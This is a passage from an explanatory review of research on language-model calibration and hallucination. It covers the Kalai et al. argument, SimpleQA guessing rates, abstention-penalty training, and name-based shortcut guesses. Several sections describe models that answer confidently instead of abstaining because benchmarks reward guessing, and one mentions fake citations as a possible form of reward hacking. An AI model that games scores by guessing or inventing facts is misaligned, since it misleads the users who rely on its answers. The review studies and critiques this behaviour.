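| Model | Base, few words | Base, sentence | Base, with reasoning | Tuned, few words | Tuned, sentence | Tuned, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.018 | 0.017 | 0.230 | 0.941 | 0.490 | 0.099 |
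| Qwen3-8B | 0.017 | 0.031 | 0.203 | 0.947 | 0.507 | 0.126 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.030 | 0.024 | 0.202 | 0.951 | 0.504 | 0.154 |

An error of 0.95 is close to the maximum, and a model can reach it only by giving the same answer almost every time and almost always being wrong. These cases are extreme, but many of the instruction-tuned models were also overconfident on other questions.

Nakkiran and colleagues compared three Mistral-7B models: the base model, a version fine-tuned on example responses with the ordinary log loss, and a further version trained on pairs of preferred and rejected responses. The preference-trained version was clearly miscalibrated. The other two, which had learned from one-hot targets, were better calibrated, so calibration worsened when the developers changed the loss. This is a single family of models, though, and in the later conference version of the paper they attribute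 miscalibration to instruction-tuning procedures in general.

Writing out the reasoning first also broke calibration on the mathematics questions, but it made base models underconfident. On GSM8K, the most common answer was nearly always right, even when it made up a modest share of the 50 samples.

### Why calibration might emerge

Nakkiran and colleagues explain their results by extending the averaging argument. Suppose a model gives its top answers 70% confidence but only 60% of them are right. It could lower its loss by reducing the probability of every wording of the top answer whenever its confidence is 70%. If each answer is scored only as right or wrong, correcting the confidence to 60% would lower the average loss from 0.696 to 0.673. They prove that a model is perfectly calibrated in this sense exactly when no adjustment of this kind would lower its loss.

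The rest of the explanation is partly conjecture. It assumes that pretraining makes such improvements when they are easy to learn. This one requires the model to estimate how likely it is to give a "Paris" answer before it writes the first word. That is plausible for a capital city but not for a problem that takes ten lines of working, which would explain why reasoning breaks calibration.

The researchers tested this by adding a small set of trainable weights to five Qwen2.5 base models and training them to directly predict the models' own answers to GSM8K questions. Calibration was better where the prediction was easier to learn. It was good except when the models wrote out their reasoning and when the smallest model answered in sentences.

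They also suggest why image classifiers, which usually learn from one-hot targets too, are sometimes badly overconfident. Developers of classifiers care about how many images the program labels correctly, and often continue training after the log loss on new images has started to rise. Developers of language models watch the loss on new text and stop before it rises. On this account, whether one-hot targets produce good probabilities can depend on how long training continues.

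However, calibration cannot rule out shortcuts. The network that ignored the earlier sentence about the male nurse gave "she" a probability of 0.6 in all 100 cases and was right in 60 of them. It was perfectly calibrated, but it wrongly favored "she" in all 20 cases where the text had said that the nurse was a man. A test would have to check those 20 cases separately to catch the error. Nakkiran and colleagues checked trivia and mathematics separately, but they did not separate questions by whether a common association pointed to the wrong answer.

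### What the text leaves out

Even a perfect estimate of $q$ is an estimate of what people write. If 40% of the texts that mention some myth repeat it as fact, a perfect predictor of those texts will repeat it 40% of the time. Nakkiran and colleagues expect their result to fail on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, for the related reason that its questions are unlike the models' training text.

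A true text can also mislead, because it omits circumstances that its author knew. Whoever wrote "The nurse said that he" probably knew which nurse it was, so for that writer the pronoun was not a matter of chance. Corielli's *When Is Next-Token Prediction Useful?* (2026) therefore distinguishes the probability of the next word given both the text and the circumstances, its probability given the text alone, and the probability that a trained model assigns. According to the averaging argument, the model's probabilities will approach those given the text alone. They will match the probabilities given both the text and the circumstances only if the text contains everything relevant.

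Corielli (2026), in *Formalizing the Sufficiency Gap*, works this out for a source that produces only zeros and ones. In one hidden state, the symbols strictly alternate. In the other, each symbol is a fair coin toss. The predictor sees the symbols but not the state. If $\pi$ is the probability of the alternating state given the symbols so far, the best possible prediction that the next symbol will alternate is

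$$\alpha = \pi + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-\pi) = \tfrac{1}{2}(1+\pi)$$

Suppose both states are equally likely at the start and the state does not change, although Corielli allows it to. After 0, 1, 0, the alternating state is four times as likely as the coin state, so $\pi = 0.8$ and the predictor gives the next 1 a probability of 0.9. If the source is actually in the coin state, the correct probability is 0.5. Corielli calls the difference in uncertainty a sufficiency gap. More training on such sequences could not close it, because the predictor already makes the best possible prediction from the observed sequence.

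Of all the sequences that begin 0, 1, 0, 90% continue with a 1, so the prediction of 0.9 is calibrated. Corielli describes the predictor as overconfident, but that is true only from the perspective of someone who knows the hidden state. The example therefore shows the limit of the averaging argument but does not contradict it. Soft targets would produce the same 0.9, because they would not reveal the hidden state either.

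In the same way, Ilse Brandt's biographer knew her birthplace, while a model that has only her name must spread its probability over many cities. Raising the temperature does not supply the missing fact. In Corielli's example, a temperature of 2 lowers the predictor's 0.9 to 0.75, which is closer to the true probability if the source is tossing a coin. But if the source is alternating, the same change raises the chance of a wrong symbol from 10% to 25%.

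Outside evidence, such as a retrieved document or another program's output, can help. Corielli represents it as a signal that correctly identifies the hidden state with probability $\gamma$. A signal that points to the coin makes the coin the more likely state only if $\gamma$ is greater than $\pi$. After 0, 1, 0, the signal would have to be more than 80% reliable. A 90% reliable signal lowers the prediction from 0.9 to 0.65, which is much better but still above 0.5. The calculation also assumes that the model has learned to treat the signal as evidence. A document that gives Ilse Brandt's birthplace as Chicago doesn't help a model that has not learned to rely on it over her name.

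## The case that rare facts and rewarded guessing cause hallucination

A model that has never read where Ilse Brandt was born can only spread its probability over many cities. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues at OpenAI and Georgia Tech calculate how often a base model with such gaps must state something false, even if every sentence in its training text is true. They argue that so many of these errors survive later training because most of the tests developers use to compare models give no credit for "I don't know". *Nature* published a revised version in 2026 as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*.

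### From giving answers to judging them

Kalai and colleagues first recast the problem as sorting examples into two classes, which statisticians understand well. Each example in their Is-It-Valid task pairs a question with an answer, and the classifier must label the answer as valid or invalid. Half of the examples come from true text, and the other half pair a question with a randomly chosen wrong answer.

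Any language model can act as the classifier. If every question has at least $w$ plausible wrong answers, the model counts an answer as valid when it gives that answer a probability above $1/w$. Kalai and colleagues prove that

$$\text{err} \ge 2m - \frac{v}{w} - \delta$$

- $\text{err}$ is the share of the model's own answers that are wrong.
- $m$ is the share of Is-It-Valid examples that the model misclassifies.
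- $v$ is the largest number of valid answers to any question. A birthday question has two, the right date and "I don't know", and 364 wrong ones.
- $\delta$ is a calibration gap. If $A$ is the set of answers above the threshold, $\delta = |p(A) - q(A)|$, the difference between how often the model gives such answers and how often they occur in true text.

Suppose people ask a model for the birthdays of 100 people, each equally often. The model has memorised 80 of the dates from its training text. The other 20 never appeared there, so for those people it gives each day of the year a probability of 1/365. This is just below the threshold of 1/364, so the model classifies every date for these 20 people as wrong, including the right one. It therefore misclassifies 20% of the valid examples, which make up half the task, so $m$ is 0.1. The memorised dates make up 80% of the model's answers and 80%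 of the true ones, so $\delta$ is 0. The bound is $0.2 - 2/364$, or 19.5%, and the model's actual error rate is 19.9%.

This example shows the reasoning behind the proof. A fifth of the true answers lie below the threshold, so a calibrated model must also give below-threshold answers a fifth of the time. But it gives each of those answers a probability of at most 1/364, and only a couple of them per question are valid, so nearly all the below-threshold answers it gives are false.

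### Why the log loss leads to these errors

The model could avoid every error by saying "I don't know" about the 20 missing people. The table compares this with other ways of handling them, assuming the true text always gives a date.

| Answer about the 20 missing people | Wrong answers overall | $\delta$ | Lower bound on wrong answers | Average log loss on their true birthdays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
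| Every date equally likely | 19.9% | 0 | 19.5% | 5.9 |
| Always 1 January | 19.9% | 0.20 | none | infinite |
| "I don't know" 90% of the time, otherwise any date | 2.0% | 0.18 | 1.5% | 8.2 |
| Always "I don't know" | 0% | 0.20 | none | infinite |

So a model can avoid the errors only by giving up calibration, which the log loss penalises. In pretraining, the training data keeps including birthdays that the model has not seen before. Spreading probability evenly over the dates gives the lowest average loss on them, but a model that does this invents a date whenever someone asks for one of these birthdays.

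Kalai and colleagues give a general version of this argument. They multiply the probabilities of all the answers in $A$ by the same factor, then rescale all probabilities so that the total stays 1. At a factor of 1, the loss changes at the rate $p(A) - q(A)$, which has the same form as the gradient on a single token's score. If $\delta$ is not zero, a small change in the factor therefore lowers the loss. A network flexible enough to make this change should end up with a small $\delta$, and its errors then follow from the bound. Consistent with this, GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards. Nakkiran and colleagues found that base models are often calibrated about whole answers too.

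### Facts seen exactly once

The 20 missing birthdays were an assumption. Nobody can count the facts that a real corpus leaves out, but Alan Turing devised a way to estimate the chance that the next observation will be new. His estimate is the share of observations so far that occur exactly once, because those are the ones that would have been new to someone who had seen all the others.

Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, used this estimate to work out how often a calibrated language model must hallucinate, and the later paper extends their result to questions and to "I don't know" answers. Let $N$ be the number of question-and-answer pairs in the training data, and let $r$, the singleton rate, be the number of questions answered exactly once, divided by $N$. The theorem covers arbitrary facts, whose answers follow no pattern. With a probability of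 at least 99%,

$$\text{err} \ge r - \frac{2}{w} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta$$

For example, suppose a corpus contains 100 million statements of birthdays, and 20 million of them are the only statement of that person's birthday. The singleton rate is 0.2, the second term is 0.005 and the third is 0.015, so a calibrated base model will get at least 18% of birthdays wrong. Kalai and colleagues also describe a calibrated model that would get at most about 20% wrong here, so the estimate is tight. With only 10,000 statements, though, the third term is 0.9 and the bound is useless. The paper's summary, that a singleton rate of 20% means errors on at least 20% of birthday facts, is a rounded version of the bound for very large corpora.

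The model in the proof memorises every birthday it has seen, even once, and errs only on those it never saw, so the errors need not fall on the singletons themselves. The number of singletons just indicates how many birthdays the model never saw. The error rate holds only if users ask about each person as often as that person comes up in the training text. Users who mostly ask about obscure people would see more errors.

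Kalai and Vempala point out that the estimate varies greatly between kinds of fact. If half of all posts about someone's lunch contain a fact that appears nowhere else, a calibrated model should invent about half of the lunches it describes. But the title of a research article usually appears in many places, so the theorem does not predict that a model will invent references. They suggest that limited model capacity may explain invented references instead.

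Birthplaces don't quite fit the theorem either, because a name makes some cities more likely than others. The general bound still applies to them, and it also covers errors unrelated to rare facts. One of the paper's examples is the trigram model, which predicts each word from only the previous two. After "She lost it and was completely out of", such a model cannot determine whether "her mind" or "his mind" should follow, because its input is only "out of". It will be wrong at least half the time if "She" and "He" are equally common. A model that doesn't use the sentence introducing a nurse as David fails in a similar way, so shortcuts can also cause errors in this account.

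### Tests of the singleton result

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the prediction by controlling how often each fact occurred in training. They first trained bigram models, which predict each item from only the one before it, on film records. As the share of facts seen once went from 0 to 100%, the share of generated records that were false rose from about 0 to about 50%. They then fine-tuned T5 and GPT-2 models on invented biographies, and having fewer facts seen only once again led to fewer hallucinations. All the fine-tuned models learned with the ordinary log loss, so the training target cannot explain why some hallucinated more than others.

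Miao and Kearns also deliberately miscalibrated some models by repeating a few training examples. When they repeated 5% of the examples ten times late in the training of a small T5 model, hallucinations fell by about 40%. But in GPT-2, which predicts only from the preceding words, as today's chatbots do, late repetition increased hallucinations, while early repetition reduced them by 8–10%.

Miscalibration alone does not prevent hallucination. The model that always answers "1 January" is badly calibrated, yet it is wrong just as often as the one that spreads its guesses. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, assume that true statements are rare among all possible statements and that every unseen statement is equally likely to be true. They prove that, under these assumptions, a model that produces statements absent from its training data will very probably hallucinate, whether or not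 it is calibrated.

### Would a richer target help?

Kalai and colleagues agree with the critics that next-word training creates pressure to make things up. A base model learns to continue text plausibly, and a specific date is a more plausible continuation than an admission of ignorance. But the critics blame the single observed word, while Kalai and colleagues attribute the errors to fitting the distribution of text when the training data leaves out many of the facts.

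Birthdays help separate the effect of one-hot targets from the effect of missing facts. In error-free text, only one date can follow "Mia Holdner's birthday is", so the exact distribution gives that date all the probability and matches the one-hot target. Replacing every observed word in the corpus with the exact probabilities would reduce noise elsewhere, but it would not reveal the birthday of anyone the corpus leaves out. A teacher model that knew the missing birthdays could help if the training also covered those people, but the improvement would come from the added facts.

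Kalai and Vempala add that scoring whole documents instead of single tokens would not help either, because the log losses of a document's tokens add up to the log loss of the whole document. They acknowledge that a real network might still begin a sentence that it cannot finish truthfully, because its computing power is limited.

### Why guessing survives later training

A base model's errors would matter less if later training taught it to say "I don't know", but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this. If a right answer earns 1 point and anything else earns 0, a random guess at a birthday earns 1/365 of a point on average and abstaining earns nothing, so guessing is the better strategy however unsure the model is. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they reviewed, including GPQA, SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam, gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench,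 might give partial credit.

OpenAI's post *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), which accompanied the paper, compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA. The last two rows of the table are calculated from the post's figures.

| Result on SimpleQA | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| No answer | 52% | 1% |
| Right | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
| Right, among the answers given | 46% | 24% |
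| Points per 100 questions if each error costs one point | −4 | −51 |

o4-mini is slightly more accurate, but it gives almost three times as many wrong answers. A leaderboard that reports only accuracy can therefore hide guessing. However, the models differ in many other ways, so we cannot tell how much of o4-mini's guessing comes from the pursuit of high scores. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) objects more broadly that Kalai and colleagues name both missing knowledge and rewarded guessing as causes but do not separate the two empirically.

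Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, come closer to isolating the effect of the reward. They trained copies of a small Qwen3 model on logic puzzles with reinforcement learning. A right answer always earned 1 point and "I don't know" earned 0, but the penalty for a wrong answer differed between copies. Without a penalty, the model almost never abstained and got about 15% of the puzzles wrong. With a penalty of 1 point, its errors fell below 2%, and it abstained on about 60% of the hard puzzles and 10% of the easier ones. A penalty of 20 made it abstain on everything. A larger model showed a similar tradeoff on competition mathematics, where a penalty of 10 cut errors from 11.4% to 2.75% and led it to abstain on about a third of the problems. The answers to these problems can be worked out, unlike a person's birthday, but the experiments show that rewarding guesses makes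 a model guess more.

### Stating the penalty in the question

Kalai and colleagues do not want yet another hallucination test, because developers would still compete on the existing ones. They propose adding a scoring rule to the instructions of the mainstream tests. The rule sets a confidence threshold $t$ and subtracts $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer. If the model's chance of being right is $c$, its expected score from answering is

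$$c - (1-c)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

This is positive exactly when $c$ is greater than $t$. With a threshold of 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points (the value printed in the 2025 paper is 2, but its formula gives 3), so a model that is 60% sure would lose 0.6 points on average by answering. Because the instructions give the threshold, one model could in principle do best at every threshold by adjusting how readily it answers.

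The *Nature* article applies the idea in what it calls open-rubric tests. According to *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026), these tests give 1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong answer and $t$ for an abstention, which leads to the same decisions as the penalties. Kalai and colleagues tried this on four frontier models with SimpleQA questions. The models abstained more as the threshold rose. But at thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9, all four scored less than they would have by abstaining on every question, because the share of their answers that were right was below the threshold.

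Moon found an even weaker response in smaller open models with 3 to 8 billion weights. At a threshold of 0.75, adding an instruction to reply with only an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. But with that instruction in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points. Abstention therefore depended on the wording and hardly at all on the threshold. When Mohamadi and colleagues told 11 frontier models about penalties of up to 100 points, the models typically abstained less than 1% of the time.

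These results cast doubt on the hope that one model will adapt to any stated threshold, but they do not refute the proposal, which aims to change what developers train models to do. When Mohamadi and colleagues trained a single model with varying penalties stated in the prompt, it responded only weakly to them. Separate models, each trained with one fixed penalty, did better.

### Can a model know when to abstain?

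Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025), in *Incentives or Ontology?*, reject the emphasis on incentives. They argue that a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, must always produce another token and has no internal sign of what it does not know. On this view, rewards could change the style of its answers without teaching it when to abstain. As evidence, they cite their own external program, which checks claims against a structured set of facts and blocks those that fail. They report that it prevented all false answers in their tests.

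The success of an outside checker does not show that a model cannot learn to abstain. "I don't know" is a series of tokens like any other answer, and the models that Mohamadi and colleagues trained used it far more often on hard puzzles than on easy ones, which requires some usable sign of difficulty. Kalai and colleagues had already countered the wider claim that hallucination is inevitable by describing a system that answers a fixed list of questions from a database, does sums with a calculator and otherwise says "I don't know". This system would never hallucinate, but it would be much less useful than a chatbot.

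Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) point out in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* that a model can be calibrated and still be poor at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. The network that gave "she" a probability of 0.6 in every nurse sentence is an example. Such a model's confidence doesn't show which answers to withhold. They simulated a well-calibrated model that gets 25% of questions wrong and separates right answers from wrong ones about as well as published methods do. To cut its error rate to 5%, the model had to withhold 52% of its right answers.

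Changing the scoring would not remove this drawback, and developers may have good reason not to accept it. Yona and colleagues would prefer that the model give the uncertain answer and say how unsure it is. Kalai and colleagues also acknowledge that "I don't know" is only one way to express doubt. For instance, "sometime in autumn" can be a better reply to a question about a birthday than a precise guess or no answer.

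## Do models invent facts from a person's name?

A person's name makes some birthplaces and native languages more likely than others, though it gives no information about their birthday. A model that has learned these links can answer confidently about someone who never appeared in its training text. The critics' argument depends on errors of this kind.

### BERT and the French actors

In 2019, researchers often tested language models' factual knowledge with LAMA, a benchmark that turns facts into sentences with a blank, such as "The native language of Jean Marais is ___". BERT did so well that LAMA's creators thought such models might replace databases of facts. Poerner, Waltinger and Schütze (2019) suspected in *E-BERT* that BERT's answers were often guesses based on names. BERT correctly gave French for the actor Jean Marais, but Italian for Daniel Ceccaldi, a French actor with an Italian-sounding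 name. For three other French-speaking actors, it gave Albanian for Orane Demazis, Spanish for Sylvia Lopez and English for Annick Alane.

To measure the effect, the researchers removed questions that could be answered from a name alone. One filter deleted questions whose answer is part of the name, such as which company makes the Apple Watch. For the second filter, which covered facts about people, they had BERT complete "Jean is a common name in the following language: ___", and did the same for "Marais". If French was among the top three answers for either name, they deleted the question about Jean Marais's language. They called the remaining set LAMA-UHN, for "unhelpful names".

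The smaller of two BERT models scored 29.2% on the full benchmark, 22.3% after the first filter and 20.2% after both. Most of the fall came from the first filter, so it had little to do with people's names. But the second filter made a large difference to scores on the facts that a person's name might suggest. The last two columns of the table below separate the questions this filter deleted from those it kept. The figures for the deleted questions are calculated from the published scores and question counts.

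| Fact | What the model received | All questions | Name suggests the answer | Name is unhelpful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Native language | Name | 72% | 92% | 46% |
| Native language | Entity vector | 86% | 89% | 82% |
| Birthplace | Name | 21% | 59% | 10% |
| Birthplace | Entity vector | 26% | 48% | 20% |

An entity vector is a list of numbers that summarises the words and links associated with someone's Wikipedia page. Poerner and colleagues converted these vectors into a form BERT could process and put them in place of the names, without retraining BERT. The model then received information about the person but not the spelling of the name.

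On the native-language questions with unhelpful names, accuracy fell by half for BERT using names but only slightly for the version with entity vectors. This helps to rule out the possibility that those questions were just harder. For birthplaces, difficulty does explain part of the drop, because accuracy fell considerably with entity vectors too.

Both versions used the same BERT weights, trained with the same one-hot target. Better information about the person was enough to make the model rely much less on the name.

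### What a surname tells a model

Researchers can't control how strongly names correlate with facts in real data. *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, from Tsinghua University, uses invented people so that the correlation can be adjusted. Each surname is associated with one value of an attribute, such as a city of birth. A person gets that value with probability $\rho$. Otherwise, the researchers draw the value at random from all the possible ones.

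Suppose there are 50 cities, $\rho$ is 0.9, and the surname Brandt goes with Vienna. A Brandt can come from Vienna because of the surname or by chance, so the probability is

$$0.9 + 0.1 \times \frac{1}{50} = 0.902$$

Each of the other 49 cities has a probability of 0.002. If a model has read about many Brandts but not about Ilse, these are the best probabilities it can give for her birthplace. A model that always answers "Vienna" for such people will be wrong about 10% of the time, and it is perfectly calibrated if its confidence is 90.2%.

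The table shows how the best forecast changes with the strength of the correlation. Its last column gives that forecast's average log loss on the true birthplaces of people the model has not read about.

| $\rho$ | Probability of the surname's city | Wrong answers about unseen people | Average log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.02 | 98% | 3.91 |
| 0.5 | 0.51 | 49% | 2.60 |
| 0.9 | 0.902 | 9.8% | 0.70 |

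A stronger correlation makes false answers rarer, but it also makes the model more confident in them. Suppose users ask a chatbot about 1,000 unseen people, and it withholds any answer with less than 90% confidence. When $\rho$ is 0, it withholds every answer and so avoids 980 errors. When $\rho$ is 0.9, it gives all 1,000 answers, and 98 of them are false.

The scoring rule that Kalai and colleagues proposed would not stop these errors either. At a confidence threshold of 0.9, a wrong answer loses 9 points, so answering "Vienna" scores $0.902 - 0.098 \times 9 = 0.02$ points on average, slightly more than the zero points for abstaining. A model that follows the rule will therefore answer "Vienna", and it will be wrong if Ilse Brandt is from Chicago.

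### The experiment with invented people

The Tsinghua researchers generated 20,000 people with a first, middle and last name and six attributes: date of birth, birth city, university, subject studied, employer and the employer's city. They put the first 10,000 people into the pretraining text, with 50 differently worded descriptions of each. A typical description begins "Gracie Tessa Howell is born in Camden, NJ." The fine-tuning data also had 30 question-and-answer pairs for each of the first 5,000 of these people. The researchers kept the others for testing.

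They trained GPT-2-style models from scratch, with 11 million to about a billion weights. They also further trained SmolLM2-1.7B, an existing language model, on a mixture of web pages and the invented biographies. Every biography was true within this invented world, so the models could not have copied falsehoods from their training text.

As the correlation $\rho$ rose, the models more often gave the value associated with the surname when asked about people who did not exist. This is the most direct evidence for the third step of the critics' argument, because the researchers changed only the correlation.

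### Why confidence stops working as a warning

The next test was whether software could detect the invented answers. The researchers took 2,000 people from the pretraining text and created a counterpart for each by changing the middle name. Gracie Tessa Howell might become Gracie Daniela Howell, for instance. They asked the model for the birthplaces of both groups and applied five detectors to its answers:

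- Perplexity measures how improbable the model found the words of its own answer.
- Logit entropy measures how widely the model spread its probability over possible tokens.
- Window entropy does the same for short stretches of the answer.
- The attention score comes from the parts of the network that relate words to one another.
- A linear probe is a simple classifier that the researchers trained to recognise hallucinations from the network's internal numbers.

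The main measure was AUROC, the chance that a detector rates a random hallucination as more suspicious than a random factual answer. It is 1 for perfect detection and 0.5 for random guessing. Some detectors worked well when surnames carried no information. As $\rho$ rose, all of them got worse, and at 0.9 most were no longer useful. The same happened with SmolLM2, where the researchers compared known people with new ones instead of changing middle names.

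The people in the second group have no birthplace, so the test counts every answer about them as a hallucination, even a sensible guess. For a real but unseen person from the same population, such a guess would be right about 90% of the time at $\rho = 0.9$. The detectors therefore failed to flag unsupported answers, which is a different problem from failing to tell false answers from true ones.

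The detection failure may also have been avoidable. A model that had memorised every biography perfectly would give Vienna a probability of nearly 100% for a known Brandt from that city and 90.2% for an unknown one, and a detector could use that difference. So the failure depends on how well the model memorises individuals as well as on the surname.

The log loss suggests why a predictive surname might weaken memorisation. When $\rho$ is 0, learning a person's birthplace lowers the loss on that city from 3.91 to almost zero. When $\rho$ is 0.9 and a Brandt does come from Vienna, the surname alone lowers the loss to 0.10, so memorising that person's birthplace can reduce it only slightly further. A detector may be unable to distinguish this Brandt from one the model has never read about. The critics are right that the loss doesn't distinguish between a correct word the model recalled and one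 it guessed from a cue.

Cheang, Chan and colleagues, in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, give a related reason why detectors that read a model's internal numbers fail. They argue that answering from a learned association uses much the same internal process as recalling a fact, since both draw on strong statistical links stored in the weights. If so, a detector may pick up that the model is retrieving something, but not whether what it retrieves is true.

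The Tsinghua researchers found the same weakness with a cue unrelated to names. They correlated one way of phrasing a question with one attribute, the person's profession. Without this correlation, perplexity separated factual answers from hallucinations almost perfectly. As the correlation became stronger, perplexity's performance fell sharply, and most of the other detectors also got worse.

### Teaching a model to say "I don't know"

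A developer might try to solve the problem by training the model to refuse. In the next experiment, the fine-tuning data included questions about unknown people, always with the answer "I don't know". The researchers then asked the model about 5,000 people whose biographies had been in the pretraining text, to measure how much it could recall, and about 5,000 unknown people, to measure how often it refused. The unknown people's names followed the same distribution as the known people's, so the model could not just learn to refuse unusual names.

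As $\rho$ rose, the models gave fewer right answers about known people and refused less often to answer about unknown ones. Models with a billion weights were no more robust than those with 100 million.

In a closer look at medium-sized models, nearly all the lost accuracy on known people came from the models answering "I don't know" about facts in their pretraining text, not from false statements. With a strong correlation, the models refused questions about people in that text and invented facts about people who were not in it, so the correlation did more than make them more willing to answer. One would expect this pattern if they could no longer distinguish the two groups well.

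When the training data included refusals for only some of the six attributes, the models did not learn to refuse questions about the others. A model might say that it did not know a stranger's birthplace and then invent the stranger's employer. This happened even without a surname correlation, so it is a separate weakness of refusal training.

### Would a soft target have prevented the guesses?

The Tsinghua experiment shows that a correlation in the training text can lead a model to invent facts confidently. It cannot show that a one-hot target is necessary for this, because none of the runs changed the training target.

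The arithmetic suggests that the one-hot target is not the cause. If the target after "Ilse Brandt was born in" were the distribution for everyone called Brandt, it would give 0.902 to Vienna and 0.002 to each other city. Training on this target would teach the model the surname rule directly. It would also prevent the model from learning that this Ilse Brandt came from Chicago, because Chicago would get only 0.002 each time her biography appeared. The one-hot target gives Chicago a probability of 1, so training on it teaches the model about the exceptions.

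A target based on everything known about the individual would be one-hot again, as with birthdays, because only one city is right.

### The theorem behind the experiment

The researchers also give a mathematical argument that good generalisation and confidence-based detection conflict. The argument uses kernel regression, a method that predicts the label of a new example by combining the labels of the training examples, usually giving more weight to those that resemble it. The labels are +1 and −1, and an output close to 0 means the model is unsure.

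The examples fall into two regions. In the shortcut region, a visible pattern predicts the label correctly 99% of the time, so the average label is $0.99 - 0.01 = 0.98$ on one side of the pattern and −0.98 on the other. In the noisy region, each label is equally likely to be +1 or −1, so the average is 0. The shortcut region corresponds to birthplaces that a surname suggests, and the noisy region to facts that a model can learn only by memorising each one.

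A detector flags an output as a hallucination if it is closer to 0 than some threshold. Ideally, the model's outputs would be far from 0 for every training example and close to 0 for new ones. The researchers analyse three kinds of kernel regression, and the table gives the approximate size of each one's outputs with plenty of training data.

| Kind of model | Training examples in the noisy region | New examples in the noisy region | New examples in the shortcut region |
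|---|---|---|---|
| Smooths over individual labels | 0 | 0 | 0.98 |
| Memorises but does not generalise | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Memorises and generalises | 1 | 0 | 0.98 |

Detection works perfectly for the model that only memorises, but that model is useless for anything new. The model in the last row most resembles a good language model. It remembers individual facts and applies general patterns, so it is also confident about new examples that fit a pattern. A detector with a threshold of, say, 0.8 would correctly flag new examples in the noisy region but miss nearly all of those in the shortcut region.

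The proof covers only thresholds below 0.98. The model in the last row outputs exactly +1 or −1 for the examples it has memorised, so a threshold of 0.99 could still separate these from most new ones. Such a narrow gap would probably help little in practice, but the theorem does not rule out detection.

The theorem also does not apply directly to chatbots. The method minimises squared error, not the log loss, and its link to neural networks is exact only for networks of unlimited width. But squared error is lowest when the prediction equals the average label, just as the log loss is lowest when the probabilities match the frequencies. The theorem can therefore be read as a consequence of the averaging argument, because a model that learns the right averages will be confident wherever the average is close to certain.

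### Tests on GPT-5 and other large models

Nobody can set $\rho$ in the training data of a commercial model, so the Tsinghua researchers used Wikipedia as a substitute. They gave SimpleQA questions to GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, ran each question ten times, and took the most common answer. They then looked for Wikipedia articles that mentioned the people, places and things in the question and those in the answer. They measured association by dividing the number of articles that mentioned both by the number that mentioned either.

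The researchers sorted the answers into five groups by this measure. In the groups with more overlap, the models rated their confidence higher on a scale from 1 to 5 and gave the same answer more consistently across the ten runs. For the two open models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, they could also apply the detectors from the surname experiment. Detection steadily worsened as the overlap increased, and in the group with the most overlap, most detectors were barely better than chance.

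In one example, the researchers asked the model which academic society elected the computer scientist Sarita Vikram Adve in 2020. The model named the Association for Computing Machinery, but the right answer is the American Academy of Arts and Sciences. The researchers compared how strongly each society was associated with the terms in the question.

| Term in the question | Association for Computing Machinery (wrong) | American Academy of Arts and Sciences (right) |
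|---|---|---|
| "computer scientist" | 0.0785 | 0.0099 |
| "Sarita Vikram Adve" | 0.0006 | 0.0002 |

They conclude that the model relied on the link between computer scientists and the Association for Computing Machinery. That is plausible, since this link is eight times as strong as their link with the right answer. But Adve's name also appears more often with the wrong society, so the model may have reproduced something it had learned about her that didn't answer the question. The overlap measure cannot distinguish the two explanations.

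Using shared articles in place of $\rho$ has a general weakness. In the surname experiment, the association carries no information about the individual beyond what is true of everyone with that surname, but on Wikipedia, two things often appear together because they are really connected. An answer with a large overlap may therefore be more likely to be right, which would justify some of the extra confidence. The fall in detection is stronger evidence, because AUROC measures how well a detector separates wrong answers from right ones within each group. Even so, SimpleQA covers all kinds of facts, and the researchers did not isolate guesses based on names. The test shows that wrong answers are harder to detect where associations are strong, but not that the associations caused those answers.

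### What names reveal about real people

A name is often a good cue to a person's race. In *Large Language Models Naively Recover Ethnicity from Individual Records*, Dasanaike (2026) tested six models on voter records from Florida and North Carolina, in which people had stated their own race. The best accuracy from names was 84.7%, compared with 68.2% for a standard statistical method that combines surname and place of residence. A model that uses names this way will be right about most people but wrong about those whose background differs from what their name suggests.

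Staufer and Morehouse (2026), in *What Do LLMs Associate with Your Name?*, measured how often such guesses are right for individuals. They built a tool that asks GPT-4o about a person by name, and 303 European Union residents used it to look up facts about themselves. Each chose three of 50 attributes and judged the answers. GPT-4o's top guess was right 45% of the time. Results for five of the attributes are below.

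| Attribute | People who looked it up | Top guess right |
|---|---|---|
| Native language | 56 | 77% |
| Country of citizenship | 28 | 62% |
| Place of birth | 39 | 38% |
| Occupation | 30 | 7% |
| Date of birth | 44 | 4% |

The pattern resembles guessing from names. A name is good evidence of someone's native language, weaker evidence of their town of birth and very weak evidence of their job. Answers were right 50.3% of the time for participants who thought their name revealed their national or cultural background, compared with 28.4% for those who thought it did not. How common the name was made little difference. Staufer and Morehouse list "name-cue overestimation" as one of three typical failures, alongside default answers such as "ambidextrous" and figures based on what is usual in the population.

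The comparison between 50.3% and 28.4% was not controlled, because participants chose their own attributes and judged their own names. The tool also gave GPT-4o unfinished sentences, such as "Harry Potter's residence is Ho", rather than ordinary questions, and told it to output only the completed last words. Some prompts contained the first two letters of the right answer, which could raise accuracy. The instruction also discouraged answers such as "I don't know", so a normal conversation might produce fewer false answers.

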